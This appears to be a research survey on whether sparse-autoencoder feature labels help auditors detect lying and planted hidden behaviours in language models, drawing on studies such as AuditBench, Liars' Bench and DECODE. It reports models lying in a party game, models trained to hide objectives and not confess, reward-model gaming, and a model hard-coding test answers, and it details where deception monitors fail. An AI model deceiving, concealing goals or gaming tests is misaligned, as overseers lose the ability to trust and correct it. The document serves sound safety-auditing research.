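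Labels can also help an auditor reject a poor detector. One feature separated human from AI-written texts with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in that collection ended with a full stop more often, so the feature was detecting a quirk of the dataset. In a separate test, Kantamneni and colleagues built detectors that each used eight features, and had a language model rank the features by how relevant their labels were to the task. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on altered texts by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, although a third task needed all eight features.

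DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, looked at features labelled as deception while models were lying. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads a faction and gains by denying it. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. The researchers then examined Gemma Scope features on transcripts of such lies. A feature for "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active, but these four were inactive in most of the examples:

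- "deception and betrayal"
- "falsehoods in political speech"
- "deception and manipulation"
- "misinformation in news contexts"

In a related test on Llama 3.3 70B, steering with features labelled as deception did not stop the model from lying either. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be inaccurate or deception spread over many features.

The labels could also be accurate. A feature for misinformation in the news need not activate during a party game, and a feature for betrayal may activate on stories about betrayal whether or not anyone is lying. Scoring the four labels on ordinary text would test this, but the study doesn't report such scores. It presents its findings as preliminary, and its samples were small. Still, it shows why an auditor should test a "deception" feature on actual lies before using it as a monitor.

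### SAE features against simple probes

The obvious alternative to a monitor built from features is a linear probe trained on labelled examples of the behaviour. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or logical entailment. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between positive and negative examples, while the five standard methods they tested against used the activations directly.

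Their main test imitated someone choosing a method without seeing the final test data. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. An SAE probe was the pick on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average result on the final test. SAE probes also gave no meaningful advantage when training examples were few or one class was rare. When some training labels were wrong or the test texts were altered, SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression.

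In one exception, a single feature that responded to ungrammatical text did better than logistic regression on sentences that the original dataset had mislabelled. Unsupervised features can't learn the mistakes in a dataset's labels, so they could be useful when an auditor has only unreliable examples of a behaviour.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) made a similar comparison for lies by Gemma 2 27B. They trained probes on one collection of lies and tested them on four other kinds. The table gives the results for logistic regression on ordinary activations and on SAE features.

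| Kind of lie | AUROC, activations | AUROC, SAE features | Hit rate, activations | Hit rate, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, on instruction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Wrong answers to questions on hazardous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

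The two perform similarly, as Moustafa and colleagues conclude, but on three of the four kinds of lie neither is better than guessing. The hit rate in the first row is high, at 0.93, but the study doesn't report the false-alarm rate. With an AUROC of 0.67, the probe must have flagged more than a quarter of the honest answers, and about 80 per cent of them if the equal-width model from signal detection theory holds. Neither comparison tests labels, since the probes choose features by their activity, but they show that when an auditor has examples to train a probe, even a perfect label would often lead to a detector no better than that probe.

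### Audits of models with planted behaviours

An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no examples of it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this situation in a blind auditing game. Teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the reward model, the system that scores answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success to inspecting active features. But the game involved only one model and several techniques, so it can't establish how much the features added.

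Researchers now isolate a tool's contribution by giving the tool to an AI agent and comparing the agent's success with and without it. Sheshadri and colleagues did this on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and further training not to confess to it. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in some runs it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

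The SAE tool ran the model on 50 generic prompts and listed the 50 strongest features at each token. A language model then discarded the positions where the features had no common theme. The tool gave little benefit on any type of model. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone and 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which did not use the model's internals. That tool used a second language model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue.

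The SAE tool did seem to help in one case. The model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE tool. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose the model as a case study from a benchmark of 56, and it was one of 12 on which they had developed their tools. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in the tool's favour in about one comparison in 130. Three other tools did better than the SAE tool on this model, with 14 or 15 successes.

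A good label doesn't guarantee success either. In an audit of a model that cheated at programming tasks by hard-coding the answers to tests, the tool listed a feature labeled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for the cheating. A higher explanation score would not have helped, because the label was already relevant to the cheating. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that mechanistic tools in general do not yet give agents clear gains.

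#### How many labels look relevant by chance

Szablewski and colleagues measured something close to a false-alarm rate for labels. They trained small Gemma models to favour Italian food or to mention submarines in military contexts. They ran each model on 50 prompts unrelated to either habit and collected the 150 features whose activity had risen most compared with the original model. They then told a language model what the habit was and had it judge whether each feature's Neuronpedia label was relevant to that habit.

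The control was to judge the submarine models' labels for relevance to Italian food, and the Italian-food models' labels for relevance to submarines. The 95th percentile of these control results, estimated from a fitted curve, served as the noise floor. Only one of the twelve models exceeded its floor, with 6.2 per cent of labels relevant against 5.7 per cent. The best Italian-food model reached 7.0 per cent, below its floor of 7.5 per cent. An auditor who found a few labels about food would therefore have had no reason to suspect anything.

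The results improved when the researchers already knew the topic. On prompts about military matters, all five submarine models exceeded the noise floor. Reading labels may therefore be more useful for refining an existing suspicion than for forming a new one. The noise floors are imprecise because each is based on seven control results. The study also used a single SAE on models with only a billion parameters.

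#### An accurate label for the wrong question

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) show how features with accurate labels can still be no help. They trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields such as colour and horsepower. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

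One tool gave the agent the labels of the SAE features that most affected the decision, as estimated from gradients. When the models gave no explanation of their decisions, the agent was 74.9 per cent accurate with this tool, 75.0 per cent without any tool, and 79.7 per cent with relevance patching, a refined gradient method that scores the fields directly. When the models had learned to explain their true rule, asking them worked best, at 81.8 per cent.

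To find out why, Zhong and colleagues added up the activity of features whose labels mentioned a field, then tested whether this total identified the fields in the hidden rule. It did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50, while the gradient methods exceeded 0.79. A feature for colour is active whenever the text mentions a colour, whether or not colour affects the decision. Even if its label had a perfect hit rate and no false alarms, an auditor could not learn from it what the model does with the information.

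All three benchmarks use SAEs that other groups trained before anyone planted the behaviours. Such an SAE may have no feature for a planted behaviour, in which case no label could name that behaviour correctly. The benchmarks are therefore a fair test of the tools auditors usually have, but not of what good labels on a well-matched SAE could do.

### Sorting features by type of failure

If many labels are unreliable, auditors could try to sort the features before relying on them. *DECODE* is an interactive system for this. It combines explanations from three language models with three scores for each explanation (fuzzing, detection and embedding), and shows where they agree. The user judges a few features, and a classifier extends those judgements to the rest.

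Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting the 16,384 features of one SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each made between 138 and 168 judgements by hand. The table shows how many features they put in each category.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation: the active texts have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
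| Missed syntax: the explanations omit a shared form, such as a word ending | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context: the explanations omit a shared topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting: two features divide one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

All three experts concluded that most failures came from the features, not the explanations, but they disagreed widely about the two kinds of missed pattern. In the intruder test, by contrast, people recognised a pattern in most features, though the two studies used different models and methods.

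An example of incoherent splitting shows why an auditor should compare similar features. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each explanation was accurate on its own, and only comparing the two features revealed the gap.

To check the categories, one of the system's developers built a reference set of 233 features with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Sorting by scores and fixed thresholds alone achieved an average F1 of 0.36 over the five categories. The individual experts did little better, at 0.37 to 0.41, but made different mistakes. They recognised 67 to 87 per cent of the noisy features, whereas the score-only method recognised 10 per cent and called 58 per cent well explained. Calling a noisy feature well explained is the more dangerous mistake for an auditor, because it gives a meaningless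 feature a trusted label.

Combining all three experts raised F1 to 0.62. But the reference set consists of features that at least one of them had inspected by hand, so this result doesn't show how well they would do on the other 16,000. Nearly all the totals in the table depend on the classifier, and its labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29 on the reference set, which contains many ambiguous features.

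Two of the three experts largely ignored the scores. The third looked at them only to confirm that features were well explained, and never changed a judgement because of them. The system's developers intend it to prepare for work such as safety audits, but they did not test whether sorting features makes an audit more successful.

### The missing experiment

No study appears to have measured whether explanation scores predict success in an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues measured audit success without scoring the labels, and *DECODE*, which scored labels, did not include an audit.

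An experiment could connect the two by giving the same agent the same models and the same SAE, and changing only the labels. It would need at least five versions:

1. labels from a strong explainer
2. labels from a weak explainer
3. the strong explainer's labels after revision against hard negatives
4. the strong explainer's labels, shuffled among the features
5. no labels, only texts on which each feature is active

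The researchers would measure hit and false-alarm rates for every set of labels, using large samples and several random draws, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* recommends. If the agent did as well with shuffled labels as with real ones, the labels would not be helping it. If it did better with the revised labels than with the originals, the likely reason would be fewer false alarms.

Researchers would also need to know which features detect each planted behaviour, regardless of the features' labels. They could find these by comparing every feature's activity on conversations with and without the behaviour. This would help them tell whether an audit failed because the SAE had no suitable feature, the feature had a misleading label, or the agent overlooked a good one. Without this comparison, a weak correlation between scores and audit success would be hard to interpret.

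Detecting a rise in success from 35 to 45 per cent would take about 380 independent runs for each set of labels. *AuditBench* has 896 runs per tool, but the 16 runs on each model are not independent, so adding models would help more than repeating runs. The models should also differ in how they acquired their behaviour, because Szablewski and colleagues found that the way a model acquires a behaviour strongly affects how easily interpretability tools reveal it. Some behaviours should have arisen without anyone planting them, because, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out, it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with natural ones.
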